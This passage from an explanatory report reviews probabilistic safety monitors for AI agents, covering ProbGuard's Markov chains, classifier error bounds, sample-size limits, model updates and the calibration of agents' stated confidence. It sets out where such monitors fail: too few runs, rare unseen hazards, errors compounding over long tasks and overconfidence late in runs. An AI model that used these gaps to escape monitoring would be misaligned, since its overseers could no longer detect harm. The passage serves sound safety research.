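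The abstract state may be uncertain. A simulator reports exactly whether a stove is on, but a monitor for an office agent may need a classifier to judge whether an email contains personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation without assuming how the classifiers' errors are related. For example, if a leak requires two classifiers to fail and each fails 5% of the time, the probability of a leak is 0.25% if their errors are independent but up to 5% if they fail on the same emails. The bound still requires a correct failure rate for each classifier.

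### Too few runs, or runs of a different agent

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household chains. For the driving chains, they calculate that a weaker form of this guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs, which they acknowledge is too few to certify the models. Even with enough runs, the estimate could be off by ten points, which is as large as the whole risk limit when θ is 0.9.

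Thirty runs can be informative when 41% of runs are unsafe, as in the household tests, but they are much less informative about rare harm. If none of the 30 is unsafe, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

In the driving chains, the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, so the risk depends on moves that rarely appear in the recorded drives. If a safe and an unsafe exit from a state each have a probability of one in 100,000 per step, the risk is 50%. If the unsafe exit is twice as likely, the risk is 67%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues left out the pseudo-counts for driving because the stronger guarantee would have required an impractical number of runs. Any move missing from the recorded drives therefore has an estimated probability of zero.

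All these calculations assume that new runs resemble the recorded ones. By default, the software samples starting situations uniformly, but real users may give the agent some tasks much more often than others.

A new version of the language model could break this assumption. The household chains describe how GPT-4o-mini behaved, and a replacement might leave the kitchen more often or use different tools. ProbGuard's transition probabilities combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so the designers would have to record new runs and learn the chain again. A Markov decision process such as AgentGuard's separates the two, so some of its outcome probabilities may still apply. For example, a test suite should respond in the same way to the same code whichever model calls it. But if the new model writes different code, the probability that the tests pass also changes. An e-process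 could test whether the new version's behaviour still fits the old Markov model, although harm could occur before there is enough evidence to detect a change.

### Long tasks and calibration

Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems can formally verify agents' plans of about 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies in their survey demonstrates model checking on tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that can require hundreds of actions. They rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "very low", the lowest rating on their scale, because it comes from one study in two narrow domains.

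A lookup in ProbGuard's chain takes no longer late in a run than at the start, but small errors in the chain add up over many steps. If the chain leaves out a hazard with a probability of 0.1% per step, the omitted risk is about 1% over ten steps and 26% over 300.

To find out whether such errors matter, researchers would have to measure calibration. If a monitor is calibrated, about 20% of the moments at which it estimates a 20% risk should come from runs that end in harm. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their estimates "well-calibrated", but they report no comparison with actual outcomes. In their example of a left turn, the estimated collision risk for a slow car rises from 47% to 57% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. The increase makes sense, but it does not show that either figure is accurate.

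A limited search found no 2026 evaluation that compares predicted with actual rates of harm for agents on long tasks. The closest studies predict whether the agent will complete its task, but an agent can cause harm while succeeding or fail without causing any.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of four language models at several points in agent runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining all the measurements hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

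Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence in each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole run. For example, an agent may be right to be 95% confident in each of ten steps. It then gets all ten right in about 60% of runs if its errors are independent, but in 95% of runs if the errors all occur in the same 5% of runs.

Training can improve an agent's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model state at each step the probability c that its run would succeed. The training reward included the term

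1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this term is highest when c equals the true probability. If that is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43. In a simulated household, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12.

The trained agent mainly learned to recognise tasks on which it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which a monitor must do to learn from the run so far. On recorded runs from three environments, a predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence in two.

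Another system, also called *ProbGuard* (2026), estimates the risk that a language model's text will become unsafe. Its training data is produced by stopping a model partway through an answer, generating many continuations and counting how many are unsafe. Researchers could collect similar data to check predictions of harm by an agent, by restarting a run many times from the same point and counting how often harm follows. This is possible in a simulator that can restore an earlier state, but not after the agent has done something irreversible, such as sending a real email.
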